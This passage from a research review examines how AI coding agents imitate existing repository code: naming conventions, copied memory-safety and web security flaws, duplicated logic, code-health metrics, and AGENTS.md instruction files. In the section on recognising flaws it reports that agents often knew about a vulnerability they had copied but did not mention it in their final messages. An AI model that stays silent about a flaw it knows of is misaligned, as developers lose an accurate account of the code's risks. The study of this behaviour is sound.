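In the mixed repositories, it mattered which files used each version. Three of the six files handled tasks, as the new endpoint did, and three handled projects. When all the project files kept the original version, use of the alternative rose from 0% when no task files used it to 21% with one, 49% with two and 96% with all three. The table breaks these averages down by choice.

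| Choice | Original version | Alternative | One task file | Two task files | Three task files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier format | `1` | `"1"` | 22% | 82% | 100% |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` | 12% | 60% | 100% |
| Response format | Plain object | Object wrapped in `data` | 0% | 7% | 78% |
| True/false names | `completed` | `is_completed` | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Errors | Returned on the spot | Passed to a central handler | 45% | 70% | 100% |
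| Choosing a label | Chain of `if` statements | Dictionary lookup | 45% | 72% | 100% |

For the last choice, the agents still used `if` statements more than half the time when only one task file used a dictionary, even though a dictionary was their own default. For true/false names, they almost never used the alternative until every task file did.

When all three task files were converted, the repository was split three files against three, and the agents followed the task files in 96% of runs. When only the three project files used the alternative, the agents adopted it in just 13 of 360 runs (about 4%). The agents hadn't simply overlooked the project files. Sonnet had those files in its context in all 45 runs where it could have copied string identifiers from them. In 22 of those runs, it explicitly discussed the conflict but still returned a number.

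The prompt in these runs included an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code, but didn't specify which ones. The percentages therefore show which files agents treat as the convention more than how strongly they copy without that instruction. The task files were also closer in subject than the project files and stored in different places, so the experiment can't separate the effects of subject and location.

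The preference for closely related code also held in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. The researchers rewrote existing endpoints to use one style or the other, then had agents add a new endpoint. For error handling, the new code matched the related endpoints in all 945 working runs that the researchers could classify, and changing another resource's code made no difference. Response formats were less predictable. When the related endpoints wrapped their responses in `data`, 70% of new endpoints did too. Sonnet always used the wrapper in two projects but never in the Go project.

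### Which file holds the example

The result depends on more than the number of matching files. Zhu and colleagues also kept that number fixed and moved the alternative between the service's separate files for creating, updating and listing tasks. The table shows in how many of 15 runs the new endpoint used the alternative.

| Files with the alternative | Identifiers, GPT-6 Sol | Identifiers, Opus 4.8 | Field names, Sonnet 4.6 |
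|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Update | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Create and update | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Create and list | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Update and list | 15 | 15 | 9 |

For Sonnet's field names, one example in the list file had more effect than two examples in other files. For identifiers, GPT-6 Sol needed examples in two files, one of which had to be the list file. Opus also needed examples in two files, but which two made no detectable difference. In another test of identifiers, Sonnet adopted a single example 1 time when it was in the create file, 3 times when it was in the update file and 10 times when it was in the list file.

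The study doesn't establish why the list file mattered so much. A plausible reason is that it is the closest match to the new endpoint, since both only read and return tasks, while the other two files change data. If so, agents copy the most similar operation they find. The placement tests covered only four combinations of choice and agent in one small project, so they don't show that list files have the same influence elsewhere.

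### Overriding precedent

Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of asking for string identifiers when all six existing endpoints return numbers. One was a written rule that specified strings and added, "This instruction takes precedence over the ID representations used by existing handlers." The other was a code snippet, `"id": str(task.id)`, with no explanation of how it related to the existing files. They ran the same comparison for wrapped responses. A run counted as a success if the code passed the hidden tests and used the requested version.

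| Added to the request | Identifiers, Sonnet 4.6 | Identifiers, GPT-6 Sol | Responses, Sonnet 4.6 | Responses, GPT-6 Sol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0/15 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 0/60 |
| Example | 0/15 | 15/15 | 8/15 | 15/15 | 38/60 |
| Rule | 15/15 | 14/15 | 15/15 | 15/15 | 59/60 |
| Rule and example | 15/15 | 15/15 | 15/15 | 15/15 | 60/60 |

The example worked every time for GPT-6 Sol but never made Sonnet return a string identifier. Worked examples help with unfamiliar libraries because they supply knowledge the model lacks. Here the model could already write both versions and had to choose between them, and a snippet by itself is only one precedent against six files that do the opposite.

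The comparison gave the rule an advantage, because only the rule included a statement that it took priority over the existing code. The experiment didn't test a rule without that statement ("return the identifier as a string") or an example with one ("do it this way, even though the existing files differ"). Either might work nearly as well. Until someone tests them, including a statement of priority is an easy precaution.

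The rule can also go in an instruction file so that nobody has to repeat it. In a separate test, a rule in the request and a rule in the instruction file each worked in all 60 runs. In the four open-source projects, adding a rule about wrapping responses to the instruction file raised success from 0 of 120 runs to 117. All three failures came from Sonnet in one project. Two runs kept the old format, and the third used the new format but failed a hidden test. These results show that agents follow a specific rule about a visible choice, but they don't show that instruction files raise pass rates in general.

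### Copying security flaws

Returning a number where a string would do is usually harmless. Copying a security hole isn't, and a careful programmer would be expected to notice one. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether agents do. They gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was, in two settings:

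- **Web services.** An agent had to build a new service in a folder that already held up to five finished ones. The new service didn't depend on these neighbors, which were all secure, all insecure or absent. There were 96 tasks, made from 24 service descriptions in four programming frameworks. To pass, a service had to work correctly and withstand a set of automated attacks.
- **Real C and C++ projects.** The researchers took 20 known memory-safety flaws from five projects, including the video software FFmpeg. They deleted the code around each flaw and had an agent rewrite it from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project either handled the danger properly or didn't. To pass, the new code had to compile and not crash on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

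One of the C tasks came from OpenSC, software for smart cards. The missing code had to build a file's path by adding two bytes to the path of its parent folder. Similar code for another type of card contained this check, shown here in shortened form:

```c
/* Is there room for two more bytes? */
if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)
    return SC_ERROR_INTERNAL;
```

The researchers removed the check from the insecure version of the repository and gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same request, word for word, in both versions. In both, the model found the similar function and copied its logic. Its code for the secure repository therefore included the check and survived the attack, while its code for the insecure one lacked the check and crashed.

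The next table shows the average results, in percentage points, when the prompt mentioned neither security nor existing code.

| Comparison | Web services, three models | C and C++ projects, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code nearby, compared with none | −3.4 | Not tested |
| Secure code nearby, compared with none | +4.4 | Not tested |
| Secure code nearby, compared with insecure | +7.8 | +35.4 |

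The study's two headline figures, 3.4 and 35.4 points, therefore measure different things. The 3.4-point figure compares insecure nearby code with no nearby code. That comparison wasn't possible in the C and C++ projects because the new code needed the code around it, so the 35.4-point figure compares insecure nearby code with secure nearby code. The equivalent figure for the other setting is 7.8 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap in both settings. In the C and C++ projects, its pass rate was 91% with secure code nearby and 42% with insecure code.

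Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger in C and C++ because agents had to study the surrounding code to finish the task, whereas they could write a web service without doing so. The choice of tasks probably contributed too, since every C and C++ task had a close match elsewhere in the project. The 35.4 points therefore apply to cases where a near-copy exists and contains the flaw. Such cases aren't rare, as an automated search found similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of the 804 flaws the researchers considered.

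The flaw also has to be relevant to the new service. Making the neighboring services insecure in ways that couldn't affect it had only small, inconsistent effects. Agents seem to copy particular patterns, with little sign that poor code nearby makes them careless in general.

### What a warning can do

The researchers then added one or two sentences to the prompt to see whether this would control the copying. The last column below gives the range of gaps between secure and insecure repositories across the five models.

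| Instruction | Effect on web services | Gap in C and C++ projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | Insecure neighbors lowered pass rates by 2.1 to 4.5 points | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing structure and style | Bigger losses from insecure neighbors, bigger gains from secure ones | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful with existing code and don't bring in its bugs | Insecure neighbors no longer hurt Claude Opus 5, hurt GLM 5.3 less and hurt GPT-5.6 Sol as much as before | 11 to 32 points, including results for the security reminder |
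| Follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities | Much better security with no neighbors; smaller losses from insecure ones | 11 to 32 points, including results for the warning about bugs |

"Follow the existing style" is a routine request, and many projects include something like it in their contributor guidelines. The instruction amplified the effect of the surrounding code. For GLM 5.3, it doubled the damage from insecure neighboring code, from 4.5 points to 9.0. An agent has no obvious way to separate style from security. Someone who writes "match the other handlers" may be thinking only of names and layout, but if those handlers lack a security check, leaving it out also matches them.

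In the web services, warning the agents to be careful reduced both the harm from insecure neighboring code and the benefit from secure neighboring code, compared with telling them to follow the existing style. The agents apparently relied less on all existing code instead of ignoring only the insecure parts.

The general security reminder is the most worth including in every request that touches sensitive code. It adds only a dozen words, and it improved security even when there was nothing nearby to copy. In the C and C++ projects, it helped in both kinds of repository. But it didn't fully offset a bad example. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol passed every run when the similar code was secure but only 68% of runs when it wasn't. The reminder narrowed this gap more than the warning about bugs did for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, while the warning narrowed it more for the two GPT models.

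### Agents often recognize the flaw when asked

Sun and colleagues tested whether the agents copied these flaws because they couldn't recognize them. They went back to C and C++ runs in which the agent had reproduced the flaw, and asked it to review its own code and say whether there were any bugs. On average, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate, at 75.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest, at 64.2%. Yet they seldom mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its final messages and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

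In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked the agent to explain why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, it cited similar code elsewhere that had the same kind of flaw. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence by itself, but these explanations are consistent with the experiment, in which changing the similar code changed the result.

Most of these copied flaws therefore come from the agent failing to apply knowledge it already has. That helps explain why the written rule about identifiers worked almost perfectly and the security warnings didn't. The rule supplied the developer's preference, which the agent had no other way of learning, while the warnings only encouraged it to use what it already knew.

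The results also suggest that asking for a quick review is worthwhile after an agent has worked from old code. However, the researchers questioned only agents whose code contained the flaw, so the 69.9% figure doesn't show how often the same question would produce a false alarm about sound code.

### Copying a pattern without using the function

An agent that imitates existing code may still fail to reuse it. The better solution in the OpenSC example might have been one shared function for both types of card, but the agent pasted in a second copy of the logic. (The task told it to leave the rest of the code alone, so it had little choice.)

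Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, measured how often agents duplicate code they could have reused. They gave four models in two harnesses 75 series of five related requests. Each request started a new session in a repository that contained the agent's earlier work. From the second request on, the prompt listed the functions the agent had written and encouraged it to use them. The agents opened nearly all of these functions, but the share of functions used in the reference solution that the agents also called fell from 83.9% to 69.1% over the series. By the fifth request, about half of the series contained logic that duplicated an existing function. Pass rates barely changed, so hidden tests would not have revealed the problem.

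Some of this may be harmless, because reuse was judged in the study against a single AI-written solution, and a different design can be just as good. But duplicated logic makes it harder to control what agents copy, because each duplicate is another example for the next agent to follow and another place to fix if the logic is wrong.

The agents also read less of the original project as the work went on. They opened 83.6% of the relevant existing functions for the first request and 35.4% for the fifth. Existing code can guide an agent only if it is in the agent's context, so a developer can't count on the agent to find a good example that nobody has pointed out.

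### Where to put a model implementation

The experiments suggest that developers who want new code to follow a particular pattern should put an example as close as possible to where that code will go. For the task endpoint, that means in a task file, preferably the one with the most similar operation. A polished example in the project files would probably have little effect, even though the agent is likely to read it. The same may be true of a separate folder of examples, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test one.

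Agents are hardest to predict in repositories where a change of convention is only partly finished. With two of the three task files converted, agents used the new convention about half the time. A team that tries to switch to string identifiers by converting a few files and letting agents pick up the pattern will probably end up with a mixture of formats, and each new endpoint in the old format will make the next one less predictable.

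For the task service, the most reliable request would combine a rule, its priority and a pointer to the code: "Return identifiers as strings, even though some existing endpoints return numbers. Follow `tasks_list.py`, which already does this." The pointer mainly brings the file into the context and shows details the rule leaves out. If the assistant must use an existing function and not just imitate it, the request can name the function and say to call it.

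### When to fix old code first

When the old code just follows a different convention, fixing it first is usually optional. Adding one sentence to the request got the right result in 59 of 60 runs and is far less work than converting every endpoint. But the new endpoint then differs from the rest, so later requests need the same sentence. A standing rule in the instruction file avoids that repetition, and the team can convert the old files whenever it suits them.

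Bugs and security flaws are different, because no warning in the study made insecure code safe to have nearby. It makes sense to fix the old code before asking for more of the same kind if all of these are true:

- The new code will do something similar, such as handle another file upload or build another database query.
- The fault could also occur in the new code.
- The agent is likely to read the faulty code, either because it sits close by or because the task depends on it.

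Before requesting a new upload handler, a developer can therefore check the existing upload handlers for flaws and leave the rest of the code for later. A flaw in the login code may be urgent for other reasons, but the assistant is unlikely to copy it into an upload handler. Fixing flaws that the assistant might copy is also separate from making code simpler or more readable in general.

An agent probably won't make the repair unprompted. One developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) observed that agents add new logic on top of existing code rather than change its structure, even when they wrote that code themselves. A developer can ask for the repair separately and check the result before asking for the new feature.

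In projects where agents write most of the code, someone has to clean up bad patterns regularly. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that had Codex write every line of an internal product, about a million lines in five months. The agent copied patterns already in the repository, "even uneven or suboptimal ones", and the code gradually drifted. At first the team spent every Friday cleaning up and couldn't keep pace. It then wrote its preferences into the repository as specific rules, such as using shared utility packages instead of writing new helper functions. Background agents now look for code that breaks the rules and propose small corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute. This is one company's account of its own product, with no comparison project, but its reasoning fits the experiments, since a bad pattern is easiest to remove before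 other files have copied it.

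## Code structure and the assistant's error rate

Smaller models make fewer mistakes on cleaner code, and agents may read less of it, but the one controlled experiment with a strong agent found no change in how well it did its tasks. Many developers expect clean, well-divided code to make assistants more reliable because its structure might make it easier to work with. In a 2,000-line function, an agent has to find the right lines and work out what a change would affect, even if the function contains no serious flaws that could mislead it by example.

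### How structure could matter

| Problem | How it could cause errors | How it could add text to read |
|---|---|---|
| Long function | A change near the top affects a variable used hundreds of lines later | A search leads to a large block, most of it irrelevant |
| Deep nesting | The agent puts a line under the wrong combination of conditions | The agent has to read outward to learn when a line runs |
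| Duplication | The agent fixes one copy and misses the others | The agent reads several versions of the same logic |
| Scattered logic | The agent changes one file but not another that relies on the same assumption | The agent opens many files to follow one operation |

Suppose the task service's update function checks whether the task exists, whether the user may edit it and whether the project is still open, with each check nested inside the one before. A developer asks an agent to log every rejected update. The three rejections are at different levels, far from the checks that cause them, so the agent could easily miss one. If the function returned as soon as a check failed, the rejections would be next to each other.

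The remedies can conflict. Splitting a long function into small ones makes each piece easier to read, but it also scatters the logic.

### The CodeHealth score

Much of the research uses CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates for each file. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score is meant to capture how hard the code is for a person to understand. CodeScene's software bases it on the number and severity of code smells, such as functions with many possible paths, deeply nested loops and conditions, duplicated logic, functions with too many arguments, and classes that do too much. For Python, it looks for 25 kinds of smell. A file that scores 9 or higher is considered healthy, and a score below 4 triggers an alert.

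CodeScene sells the tool and advertises CodeHealth as providing "guardrails for agents". Borg works there and co-wrote all three CodeHealth studies described here. Tornhill, also at CodeScene, co-wrote two of them. The studies do include results unfavorable to the metric, and their data are public.

### Refactoring healthy and unhealthy code

Borg and colleagues asked models to refactor code, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. Errors are easy to detect in this task because if a program passed its tests before and fails them afterwards, the model broke it. The study used 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems, each 60 to 120 lines long with at least one code smell. Half were healthy and half scored below 9. Five open models with roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters refactored every file. To limit costs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refactored only 1,000,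 first with a single prompt per file and then as an agent in Claude Code.

| Model | Healthy files broken | Unhealthy files broken | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% | 8.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 35.9% | 47.0% | 11.2 |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 15.1 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 2.7 (not significant) |
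| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 1.4 (not significant) |

The open models clearly did better on healthy code. The result for Claude Code is inconclusive because it broke only 45 files in all, and its break rate was about 27% lower on healthy code, similar to the open models' reductions of 15% to 31%. A larger test might find a real difference, but one of about 1.4 percentage points would matter little in practice. Claude Code's break rate was low partly because its edits were cautious. It often just renamed variables and tidied the formatting, and about two thirds of the files that still worked kept the same CodeHealth score.

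The open models' gap may exaggerate the effect of structure on everyday work, because these models seem to have restructured unhealthy files more. Among Gemma's working results, for example, the score rose for 67% of unhealthy files and 45% of healthy ones. More rewriting gives a model more chances to break something, whereas a small bug fix may not touch the tangled parts. Madeyski (2026) also points out in *Triage* that files with low scores often come with harder tasks, so a comparison needs matched pairs to separate the effect of structure from that of difficulty.

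However, the study offers little evidence about truly bad code, because around 87% of its unhealthy files scored between 8 and 9, just below the healthy range. That may also be why CodeHealth scores were poor at predicting which individual files would break. Borg and colleagues built simple prediction rules from CodeHealth, file length and the model's own uncertainty. Given one broken and one working file, these rules would rank them correctly only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

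### Writing tests and reviewing changes

In one of two follow-up studies, *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation*, Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-Coder 30B write tests for about 24,600 contest solutions in Python, Java and C++. They planted small bugs in the solutions and measured the share that the tests caught, called the mutation score. This score's correlation with CodeHealth was 0.18 for Python, 0.21 for Java and 0.34 for C++, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Controlling for the number of lines barely changed the Java and C++ figures, but the Python correlation was no longer significant. CodeHealth correlated more weakly with the share of lines the tests ran (0.01 to 0.15).

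Files with the lowest health scores also took more input tokens than nearly perfect files, 45% more in Java and 44% more in C++. The programs were short, so the difference was under 500 tokens per file. It would add up only if an agent read many such files or reread the same ones.

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) measured token use on 465 pull requests written by coding agents, from 246 open-source repositories. Four AI reviewers examined each pull request, and a fifth agent fixed the problems they raised. The researchers pre-registered the study, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before looking at the results.

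For pull requests of the same size, each extra CodeHealth point was associated with 3.5% fewer tokens for Claude Sonnet 5, 4.8% fewer for Qwen3.6 and 6.1% fewer for DeepSeek V4 Flash. At those rates, a typical healthy pull request, with a score of 9.7, would use 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one of the same size, with a score of 2.8. Complex functions and complex conditions also predicted higher token use by the agent that made the fixes, but duplication did not, although the researchers had expected it to.

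File length could explain the entire saving. The median file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the link between CodeHealth and cost disappeared for all three models. They argue that poor structure raises costs partly by making files longer, since CodeHealth penalizes oversized functions and poorly divided code. That is plausible, but a file can also be long because it holds generated code or data. Counting lines may predict review costs about as well as the score does.

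The reviewers wrote about the same number of comments regardless of the code's score, and nobody checked whether the comments were right, so none of this shows that reviews of healthy code are more accurate.

### Other measures of complexity

Results from outside CodeScene are mixed. Ramirez and Ekler (2025) compared the Maintainability Index, an older score based on code length, branching, operators and comments, with agents' success on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The correlation varied between models, according to Gullstrand Heander and colleagues. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, it varied from 0.10 in one harness to 0.44 in another, which means the index accounted for about 1% and 19% of the variation in success, respectively.

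Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models*, tested whether four traditional measures of code complexity were related to how well DeepSeek-V3 repaired programs, translated them and predicted their output. After controlling for code length, no measure was consistently related to performance, although five of the 12 combinations of measure and task still showed a significant correlation. Cognitive Complexity, which penalizes nesting, had no significant correlation with performance on any of the tasks.

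They also devised their own measure, based on where a model is uncertain about the next token and how deeply those parts of the code are nested. When they rewrote programs to lower this measure, the model's performance improved by up to 20.9%. This is better evidence than a correlation because the rewritten programs still did the same things. But the model received each program in a single prompt and didn't have to search a repository.

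How widely a change is spread across files may matter more than how tidy any one file is. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) tried to predict which of 45,769 tasks Qwen3-Coder 480B would solve at least once. The table shows how often predictions based on each set of measurements would rank a solved task above an unsolved one.

| Measurements used | Correct rankings |
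|---|---|
| The known fix, such as its size and how scattered its edits are | 84.6% |
| The repository, such as its size and folder layout | 83.9% |
| The wording of the request | 59.9% |
| All of them | 86.3% |

The best predictors of failure were the number of lines the fix deleted, the number of separate places it edited and the distance between them. *RepoRescue* (2026) similarly found that size explained only part of the difficulty when agents repaired compatibility problems across whole repositories. The difficulty rose most sharply when a fix had to keep assumptions consistent across files.

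The low figure for wording covers features such as pronouns per sentence, not whether a request leaves out a necessary fact, so the content of a request may still matter. The repository figure may be too high, because tasks from the same projects appeared in both the training and test data. The prediction program could have learned which projects were hard without learning anything general about layout. A fix spread across many files may also just be a bigger job. Some changes have to touch many files however well a developer organizes the code, though keeping each rule in one place should make such changes less common.

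### Restructuring the same code

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) isolates the effect of cleanliness by giving agents the same tasks in clean and messy versions of six Java and Python repositories. AI agents made three clean repositories messier by duplicating logic, adding unused code and merging small functions into larger ones, and cleaned up three messy ones. Tests checked that both versions of each repository behaved the same way. Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, the analyzer used to define "clean" in the study.

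Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version, for 660 runs. The requests described the desired behavior and named no files. The table shows how results in the cleaner version differed from those in the messier one.

| Tasks | Hidden tests passed | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −33.8% |
| 14 that spanned several modules | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −50.8% |
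| 13 in one dense piece of code | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| 6 control tasks in code that was the same in both versions | 0.0 points | +3.8% | −75.0% (three rereads) |

The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the clean versions and 92.1% in the messy ones. Cleaning therefore did not improve correctness, but scores that high left little room for improvement. Harder tasks might give a different result.

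Even the token saving is uncertain. The agent used fewer input tokens in the cleaner version on 16 of the 27 non-control tasks, which is close to chance. The change on individual tasks ranged from −47% to +44%. The control tasks, which should have shown no difference, differed by 3.8%.

The cleaning may have been too superficial to show what restructuring can do. In the three repositories that agents cleaned, SonarQube's measure of complexity per line fell by less than 10%. The study's largest reported saving for a single pair, 29%, came from a repository where the messy version was about six times as complex per line as the clean one. That fits the idea that only large structural differences matter, but one repository isn't enough to establish it.

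Two tasks illustrate when splitting up code helps the agent. In BCEL, a library for working with compiled Java programs, the messy version had two functions of several hundred lines, each handling every type of instruction. The cleanup divided each into about ten named helpers, and the agent used 35% fewer input tokens because it could search for the part it needed. In Genie, a system for launching computing jobs, the cleanup added helpers around the main logic but left the logic itself in place, and the agent used 8% more input tokens.

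Clear names probably account for some of the benefit. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an experiment by Le and colleagues (2025) in which uninformative names cut GPT-4o's accuracy at summarizing classes from 87.3% to 58.7%.

It is therefore reasonable for a developer who expects to change a very long function several times to divide it into well-named parts first. Clearing hundreds of minor analyzer warnings just to help the assistant is harder to justify. Refactoring can also introduce bugs. In Borg and colleagues' study, Claude Code broke 4% to 5% of the short programs when it could not run tests, so the function needs good tests before a person or an AI starts dividing it.

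## Instruction files kept in the repository

Writing an instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, takes much less work than restructuring code. These files clearly change how agents work, but no experiment has yet shown that they help agents pass more hidden tests. They are most useful for commands, rules and warnings that an agent wouldn't otherwise discover, and hidden tests check few of these.

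### What the files contain

An instruction file for the task service might look like this:

```text
OVERVIEW
A Flask service for managing tasks and projects.
Endpoints are in app/routes/, data models in app/models.py.

COMMANDS
- Install packages: uv sync
- Run one test file: uv run pytest tests/test_tasks.py
- Format the code: uv run ruff format

STYLE
- Return identifiers as strings, even though some endpoints
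  return numbers.
- Indent with four spaces. Keep lines under 88 characters.

WARNING
- The full test suite takes 20 minutes. Run only the tests
  for the code you changed.
```

(`uv` installs Python packages and runs commands, and `ruff` formats code.)

Real instruction files tend to be longer. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found an instruction file in the main folder of 26.3% of them. Among the 89 with the most stars, the share was 59.6%. A typical project's instructions were 818 words long. About three quarters of these projects had rules on code conventions, nearly as many had rules on building the software, and half required the agent to verify its work before calling it finished.

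Agents write some of this text. Many harnesses have an `/init` command that has the agent inspect the repository and draft the instructions. Zarzycki found traces of such a command in 15.8% of projects' instructions. The true share may be higher, because most of these commands, unlike Claude Code's, don't leave a recognizable opening line.

### Loading and cost

The harness adds the file to the prompt when a session starts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code can combine several files, loading an organization's policy first, then the user's personal instructions and then the project's. It loads a file from a subfolder only when it works on something there.

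By default, Claude Code reads `AGENTS.md` only if it finds no `CLAUDE.md` or `CLAUDE.local.md`. A developer who adds a private `CLAUDE.local.md` can stop Claude Code from reading the team's shared `AGENTS.md`, with no warning. It is safer to have a `CLAUDE.md` that imports the shared file with `@AGENTS.md` on its first line. Most projects that have both files already make one point to the other. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that the two files usually cover nearly identical topics, so keeping two full versions creates extra work for little benefit.

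The model receives the whole prompt again at each step of the agent loop, so even a short file can add many tokens. An 818-word file, or roughly 1,100 tokens, adds about 45,000 input tokens to a task that takes 41 steps. Providers can reuse computation for repeated text, so the extra work that the instructions cause is often the larger expense.

### Effect on pass rates

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the largest test of whether instruction files help agents solve tasks. They used 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had none. Four agents attempted each task once without a file and once with a file generated by the harness's `/init` prompt. The agents also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

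| Model | SWE-bench Lite: no file | SWE-bench Lite: generated | 138 tasks: no file | 138 tasks: generated | 138 tasks: developers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

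Generated files had no significant effect on success, but they raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the other tasks. The developers' files raised the pass rate by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and raised costs by about 19%. Most of the gain in pass rate came from Qwen3-Coder, the weakest model. The other three gained only half a point on average.

These figures come from the revised paper. The summary of the first version, from February 2026, said that instruction files tend to reduce success, and much press coverage repeats that claim. But the results in that version showed a small gain from developers' files. The gain was reported as 4%, which is the same 2.4 points expressed as a share of the original pass rate.

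Costs seem to have risen because agents did more work when they had an instruction file. Records of their work show that they ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They also generally used the tools the instruction file named. When it mentioned `uv`, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. GPT-5.2 also used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens, depending on the instruction file and the benchmark. The instruction file's length was not clearly related to cost or success.

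Instructions about testing accounted for part of the cost. When the researchers deleted these instructions from generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21% on the 138 tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success.

Overviews of the repository didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. The researchers counted the steps an agent took before it opened any file that the human fix had changed. Neither generated nor developer-written instruction files meaningfully reduced this number, although most contained an overview. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with an instruction file, partly because it kept looking for and rereading instructions that were already in its context.

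Overviews may add little because the same information is already elsewhere in the project. In a separate test that did not include Claude Code, the researchers deleted the existing documentation and example code. Generated files then improved performance by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A project with almost no documentation may therefore benefit from a generated file, though writing the missing documentation would help people as well as the assistant.

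### A smaller test with newer models

Khatri tested Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) with no instruction file, with the full `AGENTS.md`, and with a folder of topic files that the agents could read when needed. The 17 tasks came from three Python projects, and Claude attempted 15 of the tasks. With three attempts per task and method, the study had 288 usable runs.

| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
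|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full `AGENTS.md` | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files | 55.6% | 52.9% |

With the full file, Claude had one more successful run and Codex had one fewer. But the study could easily have missed a real effect, because a study of this size would detect even a 30-point change in the pass rate only 57% of the time. The topic files were also much longer than `AGENTS.md` in two of the three projects, so comparing the two changes the content as well as how agents receive it.

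To find out why the files didn't help, Khatri examined four failed attempts in which the code passed all but a few tests, and classified all four as problems of implementation, not missing knowledge. In one, the agent had the rule for a newer type of program in opshin, a compiler for blockchain code, but applied the check incorrectly. In another, for Google's Firebase library, the agent wrote a retry that ran after a failure, when the code should have refreshed login tokens before they expired.

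That classification is less certain for the Firebase task, because a sentence about refreshing tokens early might have led the agent to the right design. But Claude passed this task in two of three attempts with no instructions, so missing information can't fully explain the failure. Khatri reran this task and the opshin one under all three conditions, and supplying `AGENTS.md` never turned a consistent failure into a pass. Neither test measured the effect of a file written for the specific task.

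One warning does seem to have changed how Claude worked. The opshin file stated that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which Claude could otherwise learn only by waiting for it to run. Claude ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with `AGENTS.md`, and 1.67 times with the same text as a topic file. Average working time fell from about 45 minutes to 34 with either version of the file. However, the timing result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no similar saving.

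### Faster runs, higher costs

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), Lulla, Zhang and colleagues found that agents worked faster with an instruction file. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without the project's `AGENTS.md`. With the file, median time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell 16.6%. Both differences were statistically significant.

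This does not necessarily mean the work became cheaper. Input makes up nearly all the tokens in such runs, and median total token use rose by 1.3%. The researchers also didn't test whether the code was correct. They checked 50 results by hand, but only to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt.

These results may differ from Gloaguen and colleagues' because the studies used different tasks. Lulla and colleagues limited each change to 100 lines and selected projects whose files covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose. A good description could save time on a small change, while instructions to test thoroughly could add work to a larger one. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly. Khatri suggests that the difference may come from the agents used, which is less plausible. Khatri describes Gloaguen and colleagues' work as a study of Claude-family agents, but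 only one of its four agents ran a Claude model, and two ran GPT models in Codex.

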